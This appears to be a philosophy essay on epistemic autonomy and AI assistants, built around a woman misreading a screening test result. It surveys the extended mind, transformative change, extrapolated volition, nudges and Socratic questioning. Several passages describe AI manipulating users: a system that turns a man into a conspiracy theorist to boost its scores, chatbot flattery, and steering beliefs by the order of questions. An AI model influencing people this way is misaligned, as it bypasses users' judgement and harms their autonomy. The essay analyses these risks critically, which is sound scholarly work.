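The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project suggests that deferring about facts is much less problematic than deferring about values. One explanation is the track-record argument. Researchers can score an assistant's estimates by seeing who turns out to be ill, but they can't score its advice about how much worry the woman should accept to avoid an unpleasant test without first deciding how much her worry matters. So she has a good reason to defer about the 9 percent and a much weaker one to defer about whether to wait six months.

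### The notebook and the rented assistant

So far, the woman and the assistant have been separate parties, one deferring to the other. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a mind can include things outside the body. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of things he needs to remember. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in it and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who wants to see the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their general rule, the *parity principle*, is that if people would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, they should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

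If this is right, someone who took away Otto's notebook to make him think unaided would be damaging his mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that draw on resources outside the body. On this view, a woman who reasons with an assistant is doing what people have always done. Some of these partnerships may still be bad for her, and Clark accepts that AI brings threats as well as promises.

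An obvious objection is that Otto owns his notebook, and nobody profits when he opens it. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's mind, and to find adverts in it. The company that runs an assistant can change how it answers overnight, raise the price or shut it down. The company may also earn more if the woman uses the assistant when she doesn't need to.

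Another difference would remain even if she ran the assistant on her own computer. Otto accepted each entry when he wrote it down, which is part of why Clark and Chalmers count the entries among his beliefs. The assistant writes new sentences that she has never accepted. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for such processes, which fall between what a person intends from within and what an outside tool extends. If she starts to write down why she is worried and the assistant finishes the sentence, the thought she accepts is partly hers and partly the machine's.

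A defender of the extended mind can reply that a dishonest relative could tamper with Otto's notebook too. The notebook would still be part of his mind, but someone else would have some control over it. This reply seems right, but it means the extended-mind claim can't settle whether a person is autonomous. Otto may have more control over a notebook in his pocket than over a device inside his skull.

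### Four helpers

A calculator is the easiest case. According to the philosopher Brie Gertler, Clark and Chalmers would count a calculator as part of someone's thinking if she always carried and regularly used it. Buijsman and colleagues cite mental arithmetic as one of the best-known skills people have lost to machines, and they don't think the loss matters much. People who use calculators are not self-sufficient and have not kept their old habits, but hardly anyone thinks they have stopped governing their own beliefs.

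The woman can divide 9 by 98 on a calculator and get her risk. But if she multiplies 1 percent by 90 percent, the calculator will correctly display 0.9 percent, which answers a different question. She has to understand what to calculate when she uses a calculator, but not when she asks an assistant her question in plain English.

Now suppose she has an oracle that is always correct. This removes every objection to deference that depends on error. She would be foolish to weigh her own guess against its answers, so preemption would be the right policy. Whether she is autonomous, though, depends on the definition. Matheson and Lougheed quote Sanford Goldberg, who says an autonomous person has the reasons for her judgement and can explain how they bear on it. She can't do this if the oracle gives her only "9 percent". They also quote Thomas Scanlon, who says an autonomous person can rely on others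 as long as she has independent reasons to think they are likely to be right. She can meet this standard if she has checked the oracle's record.

Scanlon's standard suits everyday life better, since Goldberg's would rule out trusting a pharmacist. But Goldberg's definition captures something the woman lacks. Matheson and Lougheed point out that a person can collect truths from a reliable source without *understanding* them, and understanding partly involves seeing how they fit together. The woman knows that her risk is 9 percent but not why. She can ask the oracle to explain, but its explanation will help only if she follows it. She also needs some way other than asking the oracle to find out that it is always correct.

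In 1990, Keith Lehrer imagined a man called Mr Truetemp. A surgeon puts a tiny thermometer in his head, and it gives him correct thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know it's there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them. He believes it is 104 degrees, and it is. Most philosophers who discuss the case say that he doesn't *know* it.

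Lehrer says Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has no belief about how reliable his temperature thoughts are. In reply, J. Adam Carter's *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism* imagines an upgraded device that also forces Truetemp to believe these thoughts are reliable and to base them on that belief. Truetemp still doesn't seem to know the temperature. Others say this is because his temperature beliefs don't come from an ability of his own, so Carter imagines a device that rewires Truetemp's brain to give him one. Carter thinks Truetemp still wouldn't know the temperature, even if he had paid for the operation himself.

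Carter concludes that knowledge requires autonomy. On his account, a belief lacks autonomy if a person acquired it in a way that bypassed her competences and, as a result, can't easily give it up. He extends this to beliefs that a device instils in infancy, before the person has any competences to bypass.

Both conditions are necessary. In another of Carter's versions, Truetemp can drop the belief whenever he likes. He learns about the device, finds out that it is reliable and decides to keep the belief. Carter thinks this Truetemp may well know the temperature, although the belief started in the same way, because he can examine and revise it.

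A critic could object that Carter's argument depends on readers sharing his intuitions about increasingly strange devices. Some philosophers think even the original Truetemp knows the temperature, and Stich would doubt that intuitions about the word "know" should decide anything important. But whatever the word means, Truetemp has a practical problem, because if the device broke he would go on believing it and have no way to notice. An ordinary assistant doesn't put the woman in this position, because it gives her sentences that she can doubt. An assistant that shifted her views without her noticing would come closer, and so might one that shaped a child's thinking before the child could question it.

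The last case is a helper someone can no longer do without. Gaultier (2021) discusses it in *When is epistemic dependence disvaluable?* through Michael Lynch's story about "neuromedia", brain devices that give people instant access to information. After people have used the devices for generations, a disaster destroys the network, and those who relied on it for almost everything feel as if they have gone blind.

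The story shows that dependence is risky, but not that dependent people lack autonomy. Otto can't manage without his notebook, yet it gives him more control over his life. It matters more whether a person can still judge the helper and turn to another one. Suppose the woman can no longer work out a risk by herself, but she notices when an answer seems odd, asks which patients the figure describes, and sometimes checks with her doctor. She depends on the assistant but still governs her beliefs, which she wouldn't if her only way to check its answers were to ask it again.

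She could also keep her skill but lose the power to use it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that estimates whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted. It counts painkillers that people bought for their pets. A doctor may know that a patient's painkillers were for a sick dog and see the system's mistake, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licences.

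### What autonomy protects

The ability to examine and revise one's beliefs explains these cases better than self-sufficiency, accuracy or fixed habits do. It also shows what is wrong with the second step of the argument from autonomy, the claim that people no longer fully govern their beliefs if AI changes how they reason. That is true of changes they can't detect or undo, and of changes that leave them unable to judge the system they rely on, but not of the counting lesson. If the woman asked to learn the method and the assistant refused in order to protect her present habits, the refusal would limit her inquiries much more than the lesson would.

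Autonomy supports keeping some abilities. Lange's exceptions are useless to someone who can't recognise when they apply. To question a risk estimate, the woman needs a good enough sense of numbers to notice when it is badly wrong. She also needs practice in making judgements, as the Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out about deliberation in general. A defender of ordinary reasoning can therefore presume that these abilities should be protected. But some of them may be new to her, such as asking what kind of patients a system was tested on, and she may have to give up old habits to acquire them.

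She doesn't need every such ability herself. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) calls the word "autonomy" misleading, because good thinkers think with other people and respond intelligently to what they say. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy keep the word but argue that any autonomy worth having depends on other people and on tools. The woman can't inspect a medical AI system, but independent researchers can test it and her doctor can tell her what they found. This works only while enough researchers and doctors can still judge such a system without asking it.

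## Which changes in thinking a person can accept as their own

Someone who can examine and revise her beliefs may still change so much that she judges them by different standards. Suppose the woman with the positive test keeps using her assistant after it has taught her to count cases. Two years later, she makes most decisions by comparing estimated outcomes and finds the long talks with her sister a waste of time. She may have grown, or the assistant may have taken over part of her thinking. She has to judge which happened using habits she got from the assistant.

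One way to tell growth from takeover is to ask whether she *endorses* the change, meaning that she approves of it on reflection. But she could give her approval at different times:

- **Beforehand:** she would accept the change if someone described it to her now.
- **Afterwards:** once the change has happened, she is glad of it.
- **At each step:** the change comes in small stages, and at every stage she accepts the next one.

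The counting lesson passes all three tests because the learner can see what it is for, accepts each line of the calculation, and is glad of it later. A larger change can pass some of the tests and fail others.

### Approval beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul (Oxford University Press, 2014) imagines someone who gets the chance to become a vampire. Those who have already done it love their new lives but can't explain the appeal to a human. Paul calls this kind of experience *transformative*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without going through it, and changes her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can change a person in both ways.

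If Paul is right, approval beforehand is uninformed when it matters most. In Paul's example, a person deciding whether to become a vampire doesn't know what that life would be like, and she has to judge it by preferences she would lose. The enthusiasm of friends who have already become vampires doesn't help much, because their preferences changed when they did.

According to *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist's (2015) review of Paul's book, Paul's own answer is that such a choice can be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not she turns out to enjoy it. Valuing discovery won't by itself help her choose between two unfamiliar lives, since both offer it. According to *Who are you?*, Paul's central claim is that nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically. The paper adds that one might doubt whether a rational choice requires so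 much knowledge.

That doubt seems reasonable for most of the changes an AI assistant is likely to make to someone's thinking. New experiences usually resemble old ones, and the woman could try deciding by estimates for a week before adopting the habit. But even when people can foresee a change, requiring their approval beforehand lets them reject it by the same standards it would correct. The gambler who believes his number is due would refuse a lesson in probability, because by his own rule he doesn't need one.

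### Approval afterwards

Waiting and asking the person later is a natural remedy, but by then their preferences may have adapted to their circumstances. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is within reach, as a Stoic might. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with deprivation. For example, a girl whose village has never let girls attend school may sincerely say that she doesn't want to go.

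Suppose the sister moved abroad during those two years and became hard to reach. The woman might then decide that their talks had never been much use. She would mean it, but like the fox with the grapes, she would think less of the talks because they had become hard to have.

People can also come to value an option more after freely choosing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that found this effect, most often when people's initial preferences were weak or uncertain. In an extreme case, a cult that can make its members believe anything can also make them grateful for their conversion.

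When a change in thinking tends to make people approve of it, a person's approval afterwards is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, just as a positive result is weak evidence of illness if the test comes back positive for nearly everyone. Regret is much stronger evidence, because if a person regrets the change despite that tendency, something has probably gone wrong.

### Approval at each step

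Small changes avoid some of these problems, since she can understand and judge the next stage without first becoming someone else. But small changes add up. Suppose she starts by giving speed 10 percent of the weight in her decisions and her sister's advice the rest. Each month the assistant moves one percentage point from her sister's advice to speed, and she agrees because one point hardly matters. After 80 months, speed has 90 percent of the weight. Nobody asked her to approve the total change, which would have appalled her at the start.

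The same rule would have let the assistant lead her back or in some other direction. If she accepts a step only because it is small, her approval gives no reason to prefer one destination over another. Bostrom's staged route to a posthuman life has a similar weakness.

She could also ask at each stage where the steps are heading. That is an improvement, but she would again face the difficulty of judging a distant result beforehand. She is better protected if she accepts a step for a reason other than its size. Each line of the counting method is also a small step, but she accepts it because she can see that it follows from the one before.

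### Making judgements fit together

Reflective equilibrium is a more demanding kind of approval. It requires a person's rules and particular judgements to agree, which Stich thought gamblers could achieve without giving up their fallacy. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the judgements she trusts most, leaving out those she made while frightened or in a hurry. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep. In the *wide* version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

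The woman might hold the principle that she should choose the option with the best estimated outcome, but also judge that she shouldn't make a serious decision without her sister. She could give up the judgement, or restrict the principle to decisions where the estimates cover everything she cares about. Either way, she would understand her own thinking better than if her views had shifted without her reflecting on them.

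The method doesn't guarantee a single result, as a simple example shows. Suppose she finds three claims equally plausible:

- **p:** If a source has a much better record than mine, I should believe it.
- **q:** I should believe only what I can explain.
- **Not both:** p and q can't both be right, because some sources with excellent records give answers that nobody can explain to me.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose also that she accepts each claim she meets unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted. She will accept the first two she meets and reject the last.

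| Order in which she meets the claims | She accepts | How she treats an accurate oracle that nobody can follow |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, not both; or q, p, not both | p and q | Insists that its answers must have an explanation she could grasp |
| p, not both, q; or not both, p, q | p and not both | Believes it |
| q, not both, p; or not both, q, p | q and not both | Refuses to rely on it |

She can hear the claims in six possible orders, which lead to three end states, each of them consistent. If she reviews her beliefs by the same rule, starting from the two she holds, the missing claim still conflicts with them and she rejects it again. In each end state she has heard the same claims and found them equally plausible, yet she would think the other two end states were mistaken. An assistant that chose the order could therefore choose her view of AI oracles without telling her anything false.

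Reflective equilibrium is better than this crude rule because it lets her go back and drop an early claim. But if the three claims are equally plausible, she has no reason to drop one rather than another, and she could still reach any of the three end states.

She could instead assign each claim a probability without fully accepting any of them. At most two of the claims can be true, so the three probabilities must add up to no more than 2, and she can be up to two-thirds confident in each. If she then uses Bayes's theorem to revise her confidence as evidence comes in, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. This is a good solution for factual questions, but it is less complete for p and q, which are rules about how to treat evidence, and she eventually has to decide whether to trust the oracle.

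In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues recommend similar caution for AI systems that reason about values. They think a system may need to keep track of every defensible set of conclusions its starting premises support, since there may be several, to avoid dogmatism.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way for a machine to do this sort of reflection on people's behalf. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was his *volition*.

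Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea to what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if people had developed further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. This is a plan for what a machine should do, unlike an ideal-adviser account of wellbeing, and it also takes into account how people would want their wishes extrapolated.

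Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of the danger that the extrapolation could go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict themselves, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Box B is a short distance away, since Fred would agree at once. At a long distance, he would find his extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

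The AI is supposed to become more cautious as these measures increase. Where people's future depends on choices they haven't yet made, it should leave their options open. It should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

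By these measures, the counting lesson is similar to Fred's box. The question of whether the woman should replace her sister's advice with estimates is further off and probably has a lot of spread. Yudkowsky warns people against extrapolating a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and like interfering in others' lives. He says genies need different precautions, but a chatbot that advises one person at a time seems more like a friend than a genie.

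### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the broader theory that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. He had long found the theory attractive, but he objects mainly that it requires a procedure for idealising the person, and no choice of procedure seems to have the authority the theory needs.

The problem arises because people have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, unlike a simple robot whose goal is written in one part of its program. The procedure is supposed to turn that tangle into a coherent set of values. On this theory, a person's true values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

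Carlsmith considers giving a person full information, which Rosati worries would turn that person into someone else. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny machines computing something the present Carlsmith has no concept for. This being insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information might also fail to settle what a person values, since someone who learned the same things in a different order could end up valuing something else.

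The procedure could instead be the one she now favours. But she may be torn about procedures too, or favour a bad one, such as one that would lock in her present mistakes. If her present preference settles which procedure is right, she can't be wrong about it. It's also unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should outrank everything else she cares about.

Another option is to idealise a person using the procedure her idealised self would favour, but this is circular, because we would have to idealise her first to find out which procedure that is. Many procedures would also produce people who approve of them. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips, for example, might well call the brainwashing enlightenment. Adding another check doesn't solve the problem, because someone can always ask for a check on that one too.

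Carlsmith grants that most reasonable ways of idealising a person might reach roughly the same conclusions, and he thinks even partial agreement would be useful. For example, if hardly any plausible idealised version of him wanted to spend his life eating bricks, doing so would be a mistake for him. Where the idealised versions disagree, he thinks he has to choose what kind of person to be, and he can treat them as advisers rather than authorities.

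These objections are strong against a theory that uses idealised selves to define what is good for someone. They are weaker against Yudkowsky's cautious rules, which already allow for disagreement and give more weight to warnings than to instructions. But an AI system needs a procedure before it can detect agreement, so the designers' choice of procedure matters even if the system is cautious. In the woman's case, any sensible procedure would rule out her belief that she was 90 percent likely to be ill. Sensible procedures might well give different results about the talks with her sister, and then neither the assistant nor a wiser version of her can settle the matter for her.

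### AI systems that change what people want

An assistant can have an incentive to change someone without planning to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that designers usually train AI systems as though people's preferences stayed the same. They propose a mathematical model in which the way a person scores outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the system does. They compare eight goals that designers could give a system and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

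Three of the goals roughly match the approval tests.

| The system maximises satisfaction as judged by | Related test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's initial preferences | Beforehand | A therapy chatbot goes on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user approved of at the start |
| The person's final preferences | Afterwards | The system has a free hand to turn the person into someone easy to please |
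| The person's preferences at each moment | At each step | A system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist because he will then enjoy its recommendations |

Bob, the man in the last row, shows how the incentive works. He starts out hating conspiracy videos, so the first one scores −100. It also converts him, so each later one scores 100. After two videos the total is zero, and from the third onwards the system gains by having changed him. Bob objects at the first step, so a strict test of each step would have protected him. The system instead adds up the scores, which lets the later ones outweigh his objection.

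Another character, Derek, has the opposite problem. His great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into it and keep him there while he was miserable.

These examples are invented, but Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the system that converts Bob. They liken the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, to serving final preferences. That may help explain why some chatbots flatter people.

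They also propose a safer goal, under which a system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as leaving them alone, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The counting lesson might pass, since it's hard to imagine a version of the woman who would be worse off by her own standards. But most education would probably fail, because some possible future self would usually have preferred to be left alone.

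The mathematics can also be the same for good and bad influence. If the conspiracy videos were exercise classes that Bob hated until he got fit, the same scores would describe a change that many people would welcome. Both what he watches or does and how the change happens matter.

Nora Ammann focuses on how people's values change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. Elsewhere she compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the process and could have stopped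 it at any point. The third picks up the taste from a recommendation system, a case Ammann considers unclear. She presents this account as a starting point rather than a full theory.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view by asking why preferences change. When people learn a fact or think harder, an assistant can aim at what they would want if better informed. That doesn't help when people's preferences drift, or when people adapt to bad circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want a general-purpose assistant to meet the ideal of a good assistant instead of maximising anyone's preferences. A good assistant lets a person's values develop in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them. This is sensible advice, but someone still has to decide which ways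 are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran treat preference change as the main concern of AI alignment. They distinguish passing wants from practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values, and they want designers to regulate how a system affects all of these over time. They require, among other things, that people endorse the changes on reflection and that manipulation be limited. Their proposal covers slow changes, which is important for someone who uses the same assistant for years. But a system that helps form a person's values also helps form the judgement she uses to endorse them, so endorsement can't be the only safeguard.

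### Conditions on an acceptable change

Since approval is unreliable alone, a defender of conditional permission needs conditions that make it more trustworthy. The literature suggests at least four.

The person should be able to *inspect the reasons* for a change. The counting lesson gives her something to check, which explains much of the difference between it and the 80 small steps. But inspecting the reasons isn't enough. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and still reliably turns its readers into egoists. The three claims also show that good reasons can lead to different conclusions when someone else controls their order. So the woman also needs to see the objections to a change, and to be free to consider them before she makes up her mind.

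Requiring *consent* rules out the cult's drugs and the hidden steering of Bob. But nobody can give fully informed consent to a transformative change, as Paul's vampire example shows. The woman can still agree to a process, such as trying a new way of making decisions for a month, without agreeing in advance to whatever she becomes. She would be like Ammann's listener, who didn't know that he would love jazz but knew what he was doing and could stop. Consent to a process has to be renewed as it goes on, or it becomes consent to any outcome.

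*Reversibility* limits the damage when consent turns out to be a mistake. The woman can still reconsider the method and stop using it, but she can't decide to stop understanding why false alarms outnumber real cases, so reversibility can't require that everything be possible to undo. Being able to reverse a change also protects a person only if they might want to. Bob could stop watching conspiracy videos whenever he liked, but after the first one he doesn't want to. Reversibility would help more if the person set a date in advance to review the change with someone who hadn't gone through it.

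*Real alternatives* matter most when a person approves of a change after it has happened. Someone who prefers her assistant when nobody else will talk to her can't tell how much she prefers it. Having an alternative isn't enough if she has lost the skill or the friendships she would need to take it up.

These conditions can be met to different degrees, and a small change needs less protection than one that would alter how someone judges everything else. The counting lesson meets them easily. The woman's new way of making decisions might meet them, but she can't find out just by asking herself, or the assistant, whether she is happy with it. She could make her next few decisions with her sister again and tell her sister what the estimates had been leaving out. If she then went back to the estimates, her approval would be better evidence that the change meets the conditions.

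## Improving people's reasoning without being asked

A change in how someone thinks is easier to accept as her own if she agreed to it beforehand. But the woman who misread her test result asked only about treatment, because she didn't know anything was wrong with her reasoning. An assistant that teaches people only when they ask will miss many of those who would gain most, but teaching them without being asked may be paternalistic.

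### Interfering for the sake of someone's beliefs

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term *epistemic paternalism* in 1991, and the courtroom was his main example. A judge may stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's earlier crimes because the jurors would probably give those crimes too much weight. The judge overrides the jurors' own view of what they should hear, partly to help them reach a true verdict. Goldman saw no conflict between this and the principle that people should use all their evidence, because that principle is about how a person uses the evidence she has and doesn't require other people to give her everything.

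Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the idea in a 2013 book and gave it a more exact definition. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, does so without consulting her, and aims to improve her beliefs. This separates it from several things that an assistant might also do to the woman:

- *Teaching* her to count cases is not paternalistic if she has agreed to the lesson.
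- *Persuading* her to delay an operation by giving her reasons leaves her free to reject them and look elsewhere.
- *Manipulating* her means influencing her in a way that gets around her judgement, for example by playing on her fear of surgery. The aim could be anything, including better beliefs, so some manipulation is also epistemic paternalism.
- *Withholding* a fact from her is epistemically paternalistic only if the purpose is to improve her beliefs. A company that hid its test's error rate to sell more tests would simply be protecting its sales.

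Ahlstrom-Vij's main argument for interfering is that people are overconfident. They agree that others are biased but tend to make an exception for themselves, so they won't take up a remedy voluntarily. A doctor who trusts her own hunches, for instance, may overrule a statistical rule that predicts better than she does. He thinks interference is justified when the reasons for improving people's beliefs don't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and there is evidence that the practice is very likely to improve people's beliefs without making anyone's worse.

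The second condition is hard to meet for an assistant with millions of users. If it told everyone with a positive result that the risk is 9 percent, it would mislead users who already have symptoms. Asking first who the person is and why she had the test makes the condition easier to meet, but the assistant has then begun to consult her.

People's overconfidence is also an awkward basis for the argument, because judges and AI companies are overconfident too. Someone who thinks people can't see their own biases needs a reason to trust a remedy's designer other than the designer's own confidence. Evidence from trials might provide one.

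Another objection is that interference can be disrespectful even when it works, because it treats an adult as unfit to run her own inquiries. Emma Bullock raised a different problem in 2018 when she asked why better beliefs justify interference. If they are valuable because they improve a person's life, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence. If they are valuable whether or not they improve her life, it's unclear why anyone may interfere with her to produce them. The first answer is more natural in the screening case, since the woman's estimate matters mostly because of the operation.

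### Nudges and boosts

Much of the practical debate is about gentler methods. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended presenting choices in ways that help people choose better, without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the standard example of an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. More people end up with a pension, though some never considered whether they wanted one.

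Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with *boosts* in 2017. A boost builds a person's competence to judge or choose, and it usually requires her cooperation. They suggest imagining what happens when the help ends. If an employer drops automatic enrolment, new staff will probably join at the old rate, but someone who has learned to compare pension plans can still compare them.

Boosts can last, at least for problems that can be solved with Bayes's formula. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer reported two studies of a computer tutorial that taught some people to turn percentages into counts and others to put percentages into Bayes's formula. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the people who learned to use counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement.

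### Four ways to help the woman

Suppose four designers each build an assistant for people in the woman's position.

The first gives a *bare verdict*: "Your chance of being ill is about 9 percent." She learns the right figure in a few seconds, when she may be too frightened for anything longer. She loses nothing she had, but she isn't shown how to check the figure and will make the same mistake with her next leaflet. Correcting an error behind her question is part of answering it, so the assistant doesn't need formal consent, though it may still need tact. Anthropic describes a patient who wants to explore a diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed, and wants Claude to find out gently what the patient wants to know.

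The second design uses a *steering default*. It gives her no information about her risk but books a follow-up test, which goes ahead unless she cancels it. She may avoid a needless operation without any effort, but she still believes she is 90 percent likely to be ill and has lost a chance to find out otherwise. Because this design leaves her belief unchanged, it is ordinary rather than epistemic paternalism.

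The default may also fail when she needs it most, since a woman who thinks she is almost certainly ill has a strong reason to cancel the booking and demand surgery. Koralus cites a similar result for warning labels on sugary drinks, which had little effect on people with poor self-control and a larger effect on people who didn't need them. Using the default requires her consent, or at least an explanation of its purpose. A good explanation would include the 9 percent figure, and once she has that, the default adds only convenience.

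The third assistant gives her *the same facts as counts*: of every 98 people like her who test positive, 9 are ill and 89 are not. She can see from this why her risk is low. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would call this a boost, though a short-lived one, because her next leaflet will probably use percentages again. Some people would still need the final figure, because even with counts, fewer than half of the Salzburg students' answers were right. She loses very little, and since the assistant has to present the facts in some form, choosing counts needs no more consent than choosing percentages. The assistant could steer her by mentioning only the 9 or only the 89, so it should give both.

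The fourth offers the woman a lesson in counting cases, which she can also use on later test results and other warnings. She gives up time and attention, possibly on a bad day, and her old way of reading leaflets. The lesson needs her consent because it aims to change how she thinks about other things, as well as answer her question. The assistant can give her the number first and then ask in one sentence whether she wants the lesson. If it withheld the number until she finished the lesson, it would be using her fear to make her study, and most people would think that wrong even if she learned a lot.

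The amount of consent needed therefore depends on more than how much her reasoning changes. The lesson changes it most, but she would notice the lesson and could decline it. The default changes her reasoning least but could still make a decision for her without her noticing.

### Koralus's case against nudging by AI

Sunstein thinks there is little point in objecting to nudges in general because they are inevitable. Every choice has to be presented in some way, and every presentation has some influence. The screening case partly supports him, since there is no neutral way to state a risk.

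Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the argument proves less than it seems to. Many choices stay roughly the same however the options are worded, and he cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for journals' preference for positive results. Some framing effects also fade with experience. Even inevitable influence doesn't have to be designed. Old cities have layouts that often nobody planned, and calling every layout "urban planning" would hide the difference between those and the ones an official drew up. The woman's leaflet influences her by accident, but an assistant that arranges her options to produce a particular decision is influencing her on purpose, and that needs a defence.

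Koralus mainly worries about AI systems nudging people in most of their decisions. Sunstein has suggested that AI could make nudges less crude by fitting them to each person. Koralus replies that this would make them harder to police. People can argue in public about a warning label because they all see the same one, and personalized nudges would take away that shared experience. He thinks a general notice that the assistant may contain nudges would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

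He also thinks widespread nudging would make people worse at adapting. For much of the twentieth century, many employers provided a pension that required no decisions, so it was sensible to take what was given. Then pension rules changed, and people who had never planned for retirement had to start. Automatic enrolment helps them now but again spares them from learning about pensions, which could leave them unprepared for the next change. Similarly, a default that always sends the woman for the right follow-up test works only while its designers' knowledge of the tests is up to date. The more decisions the assistant shapes, the less likely she and others are to discover for themselves that the default has become wrong.

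People also discover some of what they value by making decisions. An assistant involved in nearly all of those decisions could so shape the standards its users apply when they decide whether to keep using it.

Koralus thinks a person who refuses AI help in an increasingly complicated world may become unable to act effectively, especially if she competes with people who accept it. So he wants assistants that help people without steering them, and he takes Socrates as the model.

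His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A judgement is a person's own if it would survive the relevant questions she might consider.
2. A question can lead her to change her judgement by her own standards, whoever asked it.
3. So an assistant can change her mind and leave her in charge of it, if its questions help her reach judgements that would survive further questions.

A person is in what he calls *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for a question, when such questions would not change their judgements. The woman who believes she is 90 percent likely to be ill is far from that state. The assistant could ask her how many healthy people test positive, and then whether the group has more healthy people or ill people. After answering, she would probably give up the 90 percent figure herself. Neither question would change the 9 percent figure, though a question about symptoms might.

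Koralus uses the same idea to explain what is wrong with some nudges. He imagines using a delivery app in a hurry and choosing fish from a good nearby restaurant, as he would after careful thought. A large sign showing the most popular dishes makes him worry about missing out, and he orders one of those instead. Every option is still available, but the sign has disrupted a quick way of choosing that was working well.

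### Questions can steer too

An assistant has a lot of influence because it has to choose which questions to ask. It could ask the woman only about the pain of surgery, or only about people who delayed treatment and died. It could also affect her conclusion by asking fair questions in a particular order, as with the three claims about trusting an oracle.

Koralus accepts that an assistant can manipulate people with questions, so he says it must itself be seeking the truth, like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's own view guides which questions come up, but the tutor doesn't try to win the student over, and a student who has considered the main questions may reasonably end up disagreeing. That describes a good tutor well, but the woman can't tell whether her assistant is one, because a series of sensible questions doesn't show her what it left out. She would be safer if she could ask a different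 source for the strongest case against her new view. Koralus would partly provide for this, since he wants users to control their own assistants and choose among competing ones.

Questioning also takes effort. Koralus says that trying to consider questions without limit ends in scepticism and paralysis. He requires only that people respond to relevant questions when they come up. Someone enjoying a meal with friends needn't ask whether another table has better company. But the assistant must still judge which questions are worth raising, and a frightened patient may tolerate very few.

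He goes too far when he writes that philosophical questioning appears to be the only general way to change someone's view while preserving their autonomy. By his own account, a person who looks out of the window and sees rain changes her mind without losing any autonomy. If the woman has good reason to trust her doctor, hearing "9 percent" from him seems to preserve her autonomy too. Socratic questions are most useful when she has to weigh a choice for herself, such as whether to wait six months. When she needs a number, the assistant should give it to her and let her decide whether she wants the questions.

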